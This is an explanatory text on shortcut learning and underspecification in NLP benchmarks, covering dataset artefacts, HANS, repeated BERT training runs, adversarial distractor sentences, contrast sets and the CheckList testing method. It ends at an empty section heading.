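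The second case also shows how unusual a competency problem would be. If only one review in ten contained a negation, "delicious" would indicate a positive review nine times out of ten, even if the people collecting the data introduced no bias. Eisenstein concludes that almost every word will be informative in any realistic dataset, so a statistical test cannot identify the harmful links. An auditor also needs to know something about the task, such as that the sentiment of a film review should not depend on which actors it names.

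Invariance is also an incomplete answer, because it fails for the best-known artefact, the word "not" in hypotheses. Workers overused "not" in contradictions, but removing it often changes the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features of this kind are more common in language tasks than features like "pizza". A developer can reasonably train a model to ignore the kind of food, but the model needs to use "not" and has to learn how much weight to give it in each sentence.

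Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue against removing every such link. Their toy training set has four reviews: "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets the competency assumption. A model can still memorise that "very good" is positive, and it will then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the word pairs as well would prevent this, but it would mean adding a "very good" with a negative label, and a dataset in which every combination of words is balanced contains nothing to learn.

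They also think full balance would be undesirable. People usually leave most of the context unsaid, and a good reader fills it in with likely defaults, such as that someone who gets a gift is happy. These defaults are sometimes wrong, but a model without them would understand less. Balancing had also not kept datasets difficult for long. Several dataset makers had filtered out the examples that an existing model could easily solve, but larger models typically solved the new datasets within a year or two. Accuracy on one of these datasets, HellaSwag, rose from 47% to 93%.

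A film website can therefore reasonably use a classifier that relies on the word "amazing", but someone who claims that a model understands sentiment needs to test it on enough reviews in which the word is misleading.

### Whether models use the cues

An audit can establish that a cue exists, but a model that sees the whole input may not rely on it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on RoBERTa, which scored 91% on SNLI with both sentences and 70% with the hypothesis alone. They took 300 SNLI examples that a simpler model had got right, either from the hypothesis alone or from word counts, and rewrote each premise to change the correct label without changing the hypothesis. In one example, the hypothesis was that a girl was riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, in which she was walking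 an ox in a green field, contradicted this. In the new premise, the ox was carrying her through the Sahara.

If RoBERTa had relied only on the hypothesis, it would have kept its old answers and failed. It got about 73% of the edited examples right, while a classifier based on word counts got 16%. But where the edit turned a neutral example into an entailment, RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a partial-input baseline is a warning that a model might be ignoring the premise, not proof that it is. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets and concludes, less reassuringly, that some models do rely on cues in one part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

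Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, found that length is a simple cue to whether an article is fake in Ax-to-Grind, a collection of Urdu news articles. The fake articles average 117 words and the real ones 35, because the real news is mostly short dispatches. A multilingual version of RoBERTa trained on this collection scored 93% on a random split. On a second Urdu collection, where both real and fake articles average 160 to 170 words, it labelled 99.7% of the articles fake and was right half the time. A model trained on the second collection scored 77% on the first.

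Haroon blames length, which would explain why nearly every article in the second collection looked fake to the model. But cutting all the Ax-to-Grind articles to 50 words before training barely lowered the score on the random split, from 92.9% to 92.2%. The model may not have needed length, or enough of the length difference may have survived the cut, since many real articles were already shorter than 50 words. Haroon did not test the model trained on shortened articles on the second collection, which would have helped to decide between these explanations. A sarcasm dataset from debate forums has a milder imbalance, with 42 words on average for sarcastic posts and 56 for the rest. A model trained on it scored 79% on a random split and 64% on tweets, but length may have contributed little to the drop, because tweets differ from forum posts in many other ways.

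A more direct method is to edit the cue out and check whether the model's answer changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole process. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes possible cues, each written as a small piece of code that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests keep the cues that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. A second language model rewrites examples to remove a cue without changing the correct label, and a third checks the result. *UNMASK* counts the cue as one the classifier uses if the classifier's probability for the associated label drops by more than a small threshold.

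On MNLI, the process selected ten cues, including negation in the hypothesis and heavy word overlap between the two sentences. BERT used nine and RoBERTa only six, though both had learned from the same data. Neither model used a cue that combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. This cue multiplied the odds of its label by ten, so an audit of the data alone would have ranked it among the most worrying.

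The method found no sentiment words that BERT relied on in either of two sets of film reviews. It had enough examples to test five strongly predictive patterns in one set and eight in the other, and removing them shifted the model's probabilities by less than a percentage point on average. BERT may still use words like "amazing", because each edit had to leave the review as positive or negative as before, so other words of praise or blame presumably remained. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the method misses any cue that a short piece of code cannot express, and that it often removes several cues at once, so the measured effect of each is an upper limit. In a check of 100 edited examples, 94 had kept their original label.

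The same problems have turned up in benchmarks for AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined tests in which a language model has to judge at which step an agent went wrong. The makers of one benchmark had created failures by inserting an error into a run. In 311 runs of a text-game agent, a simple word-based classifier that scored each step in isolation found the faulty step every time, while GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, found it in 58.8%. The way the errors were inserted also left an even simpler cue, because in 310 of the runs the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step.

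Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning after the error, which moved this cue to the end of the run but left the error where it was. Two general models that had not trained on the benchmark, GPT-4.1 and one other, lost 4 and 9 points. Four smaller models that they had fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels lost between 31 and 99 points. Those four had scored at least 99.7% before the change, about 41 points above GPT-4.1, so a leaderboard would have ranked them as the better judges.

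## Controlled experiments: test sentences that defeat the heuristic, and repeated training runs

When a dataset has too few examples on which a shortcut and the intended rule disagree, researchers can write more. A challenge set is a test set built so that a suspected shortcut gives wrong answers on part of it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a widely used challenge set for natural language inference. They guessed which rules models follow, then wrote sentences on which those rules fail.

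### Three ways to guess at entailment

The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" implies the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by understanding the passive, or just by checking that the premise contains the words of the hypothesis. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", it still contains those words but no longer implies the hypothesis, so a model that only checks the words gets it wrong. McCoy and colleagues targeted three rules of this kind. The last two columns count the pairs in MNLI's training set on which each rule gives the right and the wrong answer.

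| Heuristic | The rule: a premise entails... | A pair on which the rule is wrong | Right in MNLI | Wrong in MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made up of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

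Each rule is a special case of the one above it, so the counts in the upper rows include those in the lower ones.

A model would lose little accuracy by relying on word overlap. The rule applies to 2,419 of the 392,702 training pairs and is right on 89% of them. Getting all 261 exceptions wrong would lower the model's training accuracy by 0.07 percentage points. If exceptions are equally common in MNLI's matched development set, which has 9,815 pairs, the rule would cause six or seven mistakes there.

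Even these exceptions are weak evidence against the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn a second shortcut for such pairs, answering "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears, and still use word overlap everywhere else. Only 128 pairs, about one in 3,000, would then count against the rule.

However, the strict form of the rule covers only 0.6% of the training pairs, so the counts alone do not explain why a model would learn it. A looser pattern may matter more. D'Amour and colleagues mention that entailed pairs in the training data tend to share many words, and the automated audit *UNMASK* also picked out heavy word overlap as one of the cues in MNLI.

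### How the test pairs were built

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates, five on which the heuristic gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 in all. The template "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]" produces premises such as "The lawyer by the actor ran", paired with the hypothesis "The actor ran". To test each heuristic separately, they also restricted which pairs could be used. In the pairs for lexical overlap, for example, the hypothesis is never an unbroken run of words from the premise.

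McCoy and colleagues wrote the test sentences themselves, which let them rule out some other explanations for a model's answers. A model could correctly label "The student read the book" as not entailing "The book read the student" just because books don't read. They therefore chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either direction, as with doctors visiting lawyers and lawyers visiting doctors.

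As another control, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in all the relevant constructions. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can reliably get this right only if it has learned that a whole clause can follow "believed". It would be unfair to expect this of a model whose training data used "believed" only in sentences like "I believed the man".

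HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it was often unclear whether a hypothesis that the premise didn't entail was contradictory or neutral. If a model trained on MNLI's three labels answers "contradiction" or "neutral", its answer counts as non-entailment. Chance accuracy is 50%.

### What four models did

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order. ESIM processes a sentence as a sequence of words, and SPINN builds its meaning from a grammatical parse. BERT was the only one pretrained on a large body of other text. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, first on MNLI's test set and then on HANS.

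| Model | MNLI | HANS, heuristic right (three heuristics) | Overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

A model that guessed at random would score about 50% in every column. A model that followed the heuristics would score close to 100% on one half and close to zero on the other. This pattern does not show which heuristic a model follows, since all three predict "entailment" whenever they apply. DA has no access to word order, so it cannot be using the subsequence or constituent heuristic, and all its failures must come from word overlap.

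BERT's accuracy varied with the type of sentence. It was right on none of the pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". On conjunctions, it correctly rejected 39% of pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists". But it also wrongly rejected 23% of the conjunction pairs in which the hypothesis did follow, so some of its correct rejections probably came from a general tendency to answer "non-entailment" when a sentence contains a conjunction. BERT did about as well as chance at recognising that "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" does not mean that the senators ran. It never recognised that the main clause of such a sentence is uncertain too.

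McCoy and colleagues think these failures come largely from the training data rather than the models' design. They cite experiments by Yoav Goldberg in which the same version of BERT did well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. BERT very probably had the grammatical information it needed for the swapped pairs, but MNLI did little to train it to use that information when judging entailment. Design also mattered, because SPINN was trained on the same data as DA and ESIM but did better than both on the subsequence and constituent exceptions.

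People judge most HANS sentences correctly, even though some are odd. Three linguists who did not know HANS scored 97%, and 95 crowdworkers averaged 76%. The crowdworkers' average may be too high, because McCoy and colleagues excluded another 105 people who got at least one of ten easy control questions wrong. HANS is harder for people than MNLI, on which crowdworkers had scored 92% in an earlier experiment. Some of its sentences resemble ones that psychologists use because people misread them, such as "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic". But the crowdworkers did about equally well when the hypothesis followed (75%) and when it did not (77%), so their mistakes did not come from a habit of answering "entailment" whenever the words matched.

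### One hundred copies of BERT

The results so far come from one trained copy of each model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times to test whether other copies would behave the same way. Every copy started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of those examples and in the random starting weights of the classifier, the small output layer that fine-tuning adds.

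On MNLI's matched development set, which was not used in training, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also tended to make the same mistakes. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs, and all 100 were wrong on 526, some of which are arguably mislabelled in the dataset. On HANS, the copies scored fairly similarly on five of the six parts, but on the part where the lexical overlap rule gives the wrong answer, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The table breaks that part down by sentence type.

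| Pair (the hypothesis does not follow) | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The doctor visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" → "The artists saw the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| "The actors saw the author who the judge advised" → "The author saw the judge" | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| "The doctors saw the athlete and the judge" → "The athlete saw the judge" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
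| "The student was stopped by the doctor" → "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The earlier finding that BERT scored 0% on subject-object swaps was therefore true of only one copy, which happened to do badly. With a different shuffle of the training data, the same experiment might have produced 66.2%, the best result of the 100 copies. The 0% on passives, by contrast, holds for nearly every copy.

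Differences in accuracy between training runs are sometimes noise from a limited test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small image classifier 60,000 times and found a standard deviation of about 0.15 points in test accuracy. The runs in the top quarter on one half of the test pictures were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, because they had been lucky with particular pictures. Jordan estimated that accuracy on the underlying distribution varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03 points.

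Most of the 1.2-point spread on MNLI could be luck of the same kind. Two copies of BERT gave different labels to 6.9% of the pairs on average. If errors on different pairs are independent, as Jordan found them to be approximately, this much disagreement gives the scores a standard deviation of at most √(0.069 / (2 × 9,815)), or 0.19 points. A hundred scores with that standard deviation would typically span about 0.9 points. Such luck cannot explain the spread on the swaps, where the standard deviation was 17 points. With 1,000 independent test pairs, luck would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points.

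Jordan found a similar contrast in image classification. Among 1,000 copies of a network trained on ImageNet photographs, the estimated standard deviation of real accuracy was 0.03 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.26 points on sketches, which differ from the training pictures. Runs usually differ little on ordinary test data, but when Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on a small dataset of paraphrases, real accuracy varied by about two points even on that kind of data.

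The copies of BERT that did well and badly on HANS also differ internally. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten best and ten worst copies on the lexical overlap exceptions and combined the early layers of one copy with the later layers of another. When the join came early in the network, the hybrid did almost as well on MNLI as an ordinary copy. When it came in the last quarter, accuracy fell noticeably if the two copies came from different groups, but hardly at all if they came from the same group. The copies therefore seem to have processed sentences in much the same way until the final layers. Brown and colleagues call the best ten "generalising", but they are so only relative to the other copies, since even the best of them reached only about 50% on these exceptions.

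### Changing the seed in other systems

D'Amour and colleagues use the same design to detect underspecification. They train a model repeatedly, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the random choices made during training). After confirming that the resulting models have nearly equal held-out scores, they give all of them "stress tests", which probe specific behaviours that matter in use. If the models differ on a stress test, the researchers check whether the differences are too large and systematic to be noise, and whether the held-out scores would have predicted them.

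McCoy, Min and Linzen had suspected that BERT would vary even more if the pretraining were repeated too. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the larger version of BERT five times, then fine-tuned each of the five on MNLI 20 times. The 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI's matched test. The rank correlation between their MNLI and HANS scores was 0.07, where 1 means the two tests rank the models identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. A developer who picked the model with the best MNLI score would have done little better on HANS than by picking at random. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar HANS scores, so some of the differences probably arose during pretraining, before the models were trained on any NLI examples.

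They also tested the models on MNLI pairs with added spelling mistakes, negations and other changes. The held-out score better predicted performance on misspelled text, with a rank correlation of about 0.4. But HANS scores barely correlated with scores on any of these other tests, so choosing a model for its HANS score would not have ensured good performance on them.

D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned the same five pretrained networks to rate how similar two sentences are. They compared each model's rating for a pair such as "a doctor is walking" and "a woman is walking" with its rating when "man" replaced "woman". They then correlated the difference between the two ratings with the percentage of women in each occupation in US employment statistics. A model that ignored gender would show no correlation, but the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the fine-tuned models. All of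 the models were about equally good at the task, with ratings that correlated between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ones. Those that relied most on gender were hardly more accurate than the rest, which suggests that a developer could have had a less stereotyped model with almost no loss of accuracy.

The medical example is a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies and tested them on images from four types of camera that were in the training data and a fifth that was not. The copies differed more on the fifth camera than on the standard test. Scores vary more on small samples, and there were only 287 images from the fifth camera, against 3,712 in the standard test, but the difference was still unlikely to be due to chance in a statistical test that allowed for this (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave about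 equally trustworthy probabilities of disease for images from the four familiar cameras, but not for images from the fifth. A clinic with the fifth type of camera could get a noticeably different tool depending on the seed.

This evidence is weaker than that from the language experiments because it rests on ten copies and one new camera. A parallel experiment with photographs of skin conditions gave even weaker evidence. Accuracy varied between copies for some skin types, but the variation looked larger than sampling noise would explain for only one type, and D'Amour and colleagues call that result exploratory.

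### Why variation is evidence and a uniform drop is not

The subject-object swaps demonstrate underspecification directly. One copy of BERT got none of them right and another got 66% right, although both scored about 84% on MNLI. The better copy shows that a model could reach that MNLI score without failing the swaps as badly as the worse copy did. The training data and the MNLI score did not determine how well a copy handled the swaps, so the result depended on chance.

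The results on passive sentences are harder to interpret because every copy failed on them. The failure could be structural, or training could favour the same shortcut every time even though MNLI does not require it. As with any test, the examples could also be mislabelled or unreasonably hard. All three explanations predict uniformly low scores, so training another hundred copies would not distinguish them.

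The linguists' 97% makes a general fault in the test unlikely. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT learned to get the passives right without losing accuracy on MNLI, which counts against a structural conflict. The most likely explanation is that a model could handle passives and do equally well on MNLI, but ordinary fine-tuning almost always produces one that doesn't handle them. Changing the seed explores only some of the models that a pipeline could return, so D'Amour and colleagues call their protocol conservative.

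Variation between runs also limits what one can conclude about a type of model. If one trained copy of an architecture beats one trained copy of another on HANS, the difference may come from the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes an individual trained model, and that comparing architectures or training methods requires several runs of each.

### Distractor sentences and contrast sets

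Two years before HANS, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested reading-comprehension models for a similar reliance on matching words. They added one sentence to the end of a SQuAD passage without changing the question or the right answer. One passage says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. A leading model answered correctly until Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." It then answered "Jeff Dean".

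A program drafted each sentence by changing key words in the question to antonyms or to similar names and numbers, inventing an answer of the right type, and turning the result into a statement. From "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and others removed any sentence that was still ungrammatical or conflicted with the right answer. This left up to five sentences for each question, and the main version of the test used whichever one made the model's answer worst.

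The average F1 of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4, partly because the test used the worst of several attempts. This lowers human scores too, since anyone who answers a question several times is more likely to make at least one mistake. A second version avoids this by adding one of the approved sentences at random. In that version, the human score fell by 3.4 points, from 92.6 to 89.2, while the models' average fell by about 29 points, to 46.6.

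Jia and Liang distinguish this weakness from the better-known oversensitivity of image classifiers, which can change their answer when someone adds noise too faint for people to see. The reading models were "overstable" because they treated the added sentence as if it answered the question, even though the changed words gave it a different meaning. The BERT models that gave the same answer when subject and object were swapped had the same weakness.

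Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that everyone who builds a dataset should also test for overstability. The dataset's builders make small edits to examples from the test set, usually so that the right answer changes. For instance, in "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", the selection comes before the progression. Changing "once" to "before" reverses that order and leaves nearly every other word in place, so a model that relies on those other words will tend to give its old answer.

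Formally, a contrast set for an example x is a sample of pairs (x′, y′), where x′ is an input within a small distance ε of x and y′ is its correct label. In practice, Gardner and colleagues let experts judge what counts as a small change. They measure both accuracy and consistency, the share of contrast sets on which a model gets every item right. If a model got 90% of items right and its errors were independent, it would get every item right in only 59% (0.9⁵) of five-item sets, so consistency is not directly comparable with accuracy.

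Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten existing datasets, from film reviews to questions about pairs of photographs. In many cases, one person could produce about 1,000 good examples in a week. Leading models did worse on the edited examples than on the original test sets, by up to 25% on some datasets. The editors did not see any model's answers while they worked, although Gardner and colleagues allow checking a few early results to decide which phenomena are worth the effort.

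### Do tests chosen to be hard measure ability?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that benchmark scores had become misleadingly high, but object to replacing i.i.d. tests with ones chosen to be hard. Any model that makes mistakes would score zero on a test made up only of examples it gets wrong, and that score wouldn't show whether the model has the ability the test is supposed to measure. They write that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient to create ...".

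They mainly criticise adversarial filtering, in which the makers of a dataset keep only the examples that some existing model gets wrong. Suppose models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made up of A's 100 mistakes, A scores zero and B about 90%, although they are equally accurate on the full set. Researchers could then rank higher on the leaderboard by building models whose mistakes differ from A's, without making them more accurate overall. Filtering also removes the examples A already gets right, which may cover much of what the task requires.

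Bowman and Dahl have a milder reservation about tests written by experts, who tend to concentrate on phenomena they already study. They think this is acceptable for diagnosing a particular failure, but a poor way to set a whole field's priorities. They would rather have better i.i.d. benchmarks, with wider coverage, more reliable labels and enough examples to detect small improvements.

The objection to filtering does not apply to HANS. McCoy and colleagues did not select pairs that a model had got wrong, and the heuristics give the right answer on half of their pairs. If the sentences were merely hard, scores should have fallen on both halves, as the crowdworkers' did. BERT averaged 97% on the half where the heuristics work and 12% on the other. Contrast sets and the distractor test with a randomly chosen sentence do not depend on a particular model's mistakes either. Bowman and Dahl themselves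 cite HANS and CheckList as evidence that top leaderboard systems fail on simple cases, and they call contrast sets a promising way to improve benchmarks.

Using an ordinary i.i.d. test to measure reliance on word overlap would also be very expensive. MNLI has 261 exceptions in 392,702 pairs, and at that rate a test set would need about 1.5 million pairs to include 1,000 exceptions. Bowman and Dahl estimate that even 500,000 pairs with ten labels each would cost over a million dollars. Changing how people collect the data, as they recommend, could make exceptions more common, but someone would still have to decide which exceptions matter and how many to include, much as HANS's creators did.

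Bowman and Dahl are right, however, that failing such a test does not show that a model lacks an ability. BERT can evidently tell subjects from objects in other tasks, and some copies applied the distinction to many of the swapped pairs. A HANS score also does not measure how often a model errs in ordinary use. BERT was right on 95% of the lexical overlap pairs that fit the rule and 16% of the exceptions. The two kinds are equally common in HANS, so its average there is about 55%. If they were mixed in the proportions found in MNLI, the same model would score about 86%.

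## How CheckList works

CheckList is a general procedure for writing tests for any language task, whereas McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test for three suspected shortcuts in one task. CheckList comes with free software that generates the test sentences and scores the answers. Ribeiro and colleagues took its main ideas from software engineering, where testers had long worked with programs that have too many possible inputs to check every one.

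### Ideas from software testing

In black-box testing, also called behavioural testing, a tester compares what a program does with what it is supposed to do, without reading its code. Beizer (1995), in *Black-Box Testing*, teaches the method using tax preparation software. Someone who knows the tax rules can enter a salary and check the tax due without knowing how the program calculates it. Ribeiro and colleagues test language models the same way. The tester only has to send text and read the model's predictions, so the same tests work on models trained on different data and on commercial models whose owners keep the details secret.

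Examining a model's internal representations can also give a misleading picture of how it behaves. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a classifier trained on BERT's internal representations recognised names with 96.7% accuracy. Yet copies of BERT fine-tuned to classify sentiment or detect duplicate questions still handled names badly.

Testers also learned not to rely on random inputs. *Functional Testing*, a textbook chapter drafted in 2002, gives the example of a program that solves quadratic equations, ax² + bx + c = 0. The usual formula divides by 2a, so the program fails when a is zero unless it handles that case separately. If a can be any of the 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit integer, a million random tests have about a 0.02% chance of including zero. A tester who thinks about the formula will try zero first. The chapter therefore recommends dividing the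 possible inputs into classes that the program probably treats alike, and testing some from each class. It adds that the best tests would be quite different if the goal were to measure how dependable a program is rather than find its faults. CheckList is meant to find faults, whereas held-out scores measure dependability.

One of the two kinds of test that CheckList borrows from software engineering is the unit test, which runs one small part of a program on a simple input with a known output, such as checking that a sorting function turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. Developers rarely build a modern language model from separate parts, so CheckList tests small skills instead.

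Metamorphic tests are used when nobody knows the right output, a situation testers call the oracle problem. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that calculates sines. If the program returns −0.5365 for sin(12), a tester may have no independent way to check the figure. But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the program should give the same result for 12 and for π − 12. A rule like this is called a metamorphic relation. If the two results differ by more than rounding error, the program has a bug.

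The relation can also be an inequality. For example, adding a word to a search query should not increase the number of results. When Segura and colleagues searched Google, they got about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing". These counts satisfy the relation, and the test works even if neither count is correct.

T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed the technique in a 1998 report, now online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). They noted that it generally requires knowledge of the problem, since someone has to know which relations should hold. After that, testing takes little effort. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a single relation can check any number of automatically generated cases without correct answers. Developers now use the technique on large language models too. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural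 Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations for language tasks from earlier research and used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on three models. *LLMORPH* (2026) presents a tool with 36 relations, and users can add their own.

### Ten capabilities and three types of test

A CheckList user fills in a matrix. Each row is a capability, meaning a general language skill, and each column is a type of test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest considering at least ten capabilities.

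| Capability | What it covers | Example of expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and parts of speech | Words that matter for the task | "That is a private aircraft" is neutral |
| Taxonomy | Synonyms, antonyms, categories | Becoming "more optimistic" means the same as becoming "less pessimistic" |
| Robustness | Typos and irrelevant changes | "Thakns" for "thanks" leaves the sentiment unchanged |
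| Named entities | People, places, organisations | Changing San Jose to Denver leaves the sentiment unchanged |
| Fairness | Equal treatment of social groups | "I am a black woman" is neutral |
| Temporal | The order of events | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" is positive |
| Negation | "Not" and its equivalents | "The food is not poor" is positive or neutral |
| Coreference | Whom a pronoun refers to | If Melissa and Antonio are friends and "he is a journalist", the journalist is Antonio |
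| Semantic roles | Who did what to whom | "Does Anna love Benjamin?" means the same as "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" |
| Logic | Symmetry, consistency, conjunctions | Swapping the two questions in a pair does not affect whether they are duplicates |

In their conference talk, Ribeiro and colleagues explained that one list of skills can serve many tasks because tasks require much the same skills, although the right behaviour depends on the task. Changing a person's name in a tweet should not affect its sentiment. In a pair of possibly duplicate questions, changing the name in both should not affect whether they are duplicates, but changing it in only one means they no longer are.

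The columns of the matrix are the three types of test. A Minimum Functionality test (MFT) is CheckList's version of a unit test, a set of simple labelled examples that check one behaviour. An Invariance test (INV) changes a text in a way that should not change the prediction. A Directional Expectation test (DIR) changes a text in a way that should move the prediction in a known direction or to a known label. INV and DIR are metamorphic tests. A cell can hold several tests, or none, since not every type suits every capability.

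### The test types as functions

*Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) defines the three types formally. A test case is a pair (X, b), where X is a list of inputs and b is an expectation function. For each input, the model returns a list of probabilities ŷ, one for each label, and argmax ŷ is the most probable label. The function b takes the predictions for all the inputs in X and returns 1 if the model behaves as expected and 0 otherwise.

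In an MFT, X contains one input, and its correct label is y:

b = 1 if argmax ŷ = y.

In an INV, X contains an original text, numbered 0, and one or more changed versions, numbered from 1:

b = 1 if argmax ŷ₀ = argmax ŷᵢ for every changed version i.

A DIR has the same kind of list, along with a comparison function δ, which returns 1 if the prediction moved in an acceptable way:

b = 1 if δ(ŷ₀, ŷᵢ) = 1 for every changed version i.

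A functionality F is one specific expected behaviour, such as "a negated positive statement is negative", and includes many test cases. Its pass rate is the average of b over those cases:

pass rate of F = (1/|F|) × Σ b.

The failure rate is 1 minus the pass rate.

Only the definition of an MFT uses the correct label y. The other two types compare the model's predictions with each other, so a developer can run them on unlabelled text, such as customer messages. Even a DIR with a target label doesn't need labelled text, because the change determines the label. For example, if one question in a pair asks how many people live in England, and the tester changes the other to ask for the population of Turkey, the new pair is not a duplicate, whatever the original pair was.

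As with contrast sets, a model passes a case only if it gets every version right, so cases with more versions are harder to pass. Failure rates are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of versions.

### Thresholds

In Ribeiro and colleagues' INV tests, a model fails only if its predicted label changes and its probability also changes by more than 0.1. This threshold excludes label changes caused by small shifts in probability near the boundary between two labels. Luz de Araujo and Roth's definition counts every change of label as a failure.

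The sentiment tests need another rule because the BERT and RoBERTa models tested had learned only two labels, positive and negative. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between 1/3 and 2/3. The table applies both rules to three invented predictions.

| Probability of "positive", before → after | Label, before → after | Change | CheckList result |
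|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 → 0.64 | positive → neutral | 0.04 | Pass |
| 0.97 → 0.81 | positive → positive | 0.16 | Pass |
| 0.74 → 0.58 | positive → neutral | 0.16 | Fail |

The DIR tests for sentiment also have a tolerance of 0.1. After the tester adds an insult to a tweet, the model fails if the tweet's sentiment score rises by more than 0.1. The score does not have to fall, since the tweet may already have the lowest possible score.

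### Generating the cases

A tester can write cases from scratch or change existing texts. Writing from scratch suits behaviours that are rare in the available data, but it is slow, and people run out of ideas. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) included several tools in *CheckList* to speed up the writing.

The simplest way to generate test cases is with a template, which is a sentence with gaps and a list of words for each gap. The software fills the gaps with every combination of these words (their Cartesian product). It includes ready-made lists, or lexicons, for common categories such as first names, surnames, cities, countries, nationalities and religions. The names and places come from Wikidata, a public database, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that they are skewed towards names found on Wikipedia.

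For other gaps, the software can get suggestions from RoBERTa, which, like BERT, learned to predict hidden words during pretraining. Given "I really ___ the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", among others. The tester sorts these into positive, negative and neutral lists, which other templates can reuse. The sorting is necessary because RoBERTa's suggestions fit the sentence but may change its meaning. To replace "good" in "This is a good movie", it suggests "great", but also "bad", "terrible" and "horror". When the missing word does not affect the label, as in "This is a good ___", the tester can often use the suggestions unsorted.

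A tester can make altered copies of existing texts with a short piece of code called a perturbation function. One example in the software's documentation replaces "John" with "Luke" in one copy and "Mark" in another, and skips any text that does not mention John. Ready-made functions swap names and places, add typos, expand or contract phrases like "is not", and insert negations. Perturbation functions are harder to write than templates, but each can produce thousands of test cases from real text.

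The software then saves all the texts to a file. The developer runs the model on them in any way they like and loads the predictions back, and the software reports each test's failure rate with examples of failures. Ribeiro and colleagues typically used 500 cases per test. The developer can save a finished suite and run it on the next version of the model or on a competitor's.

### A small suite from start to finish

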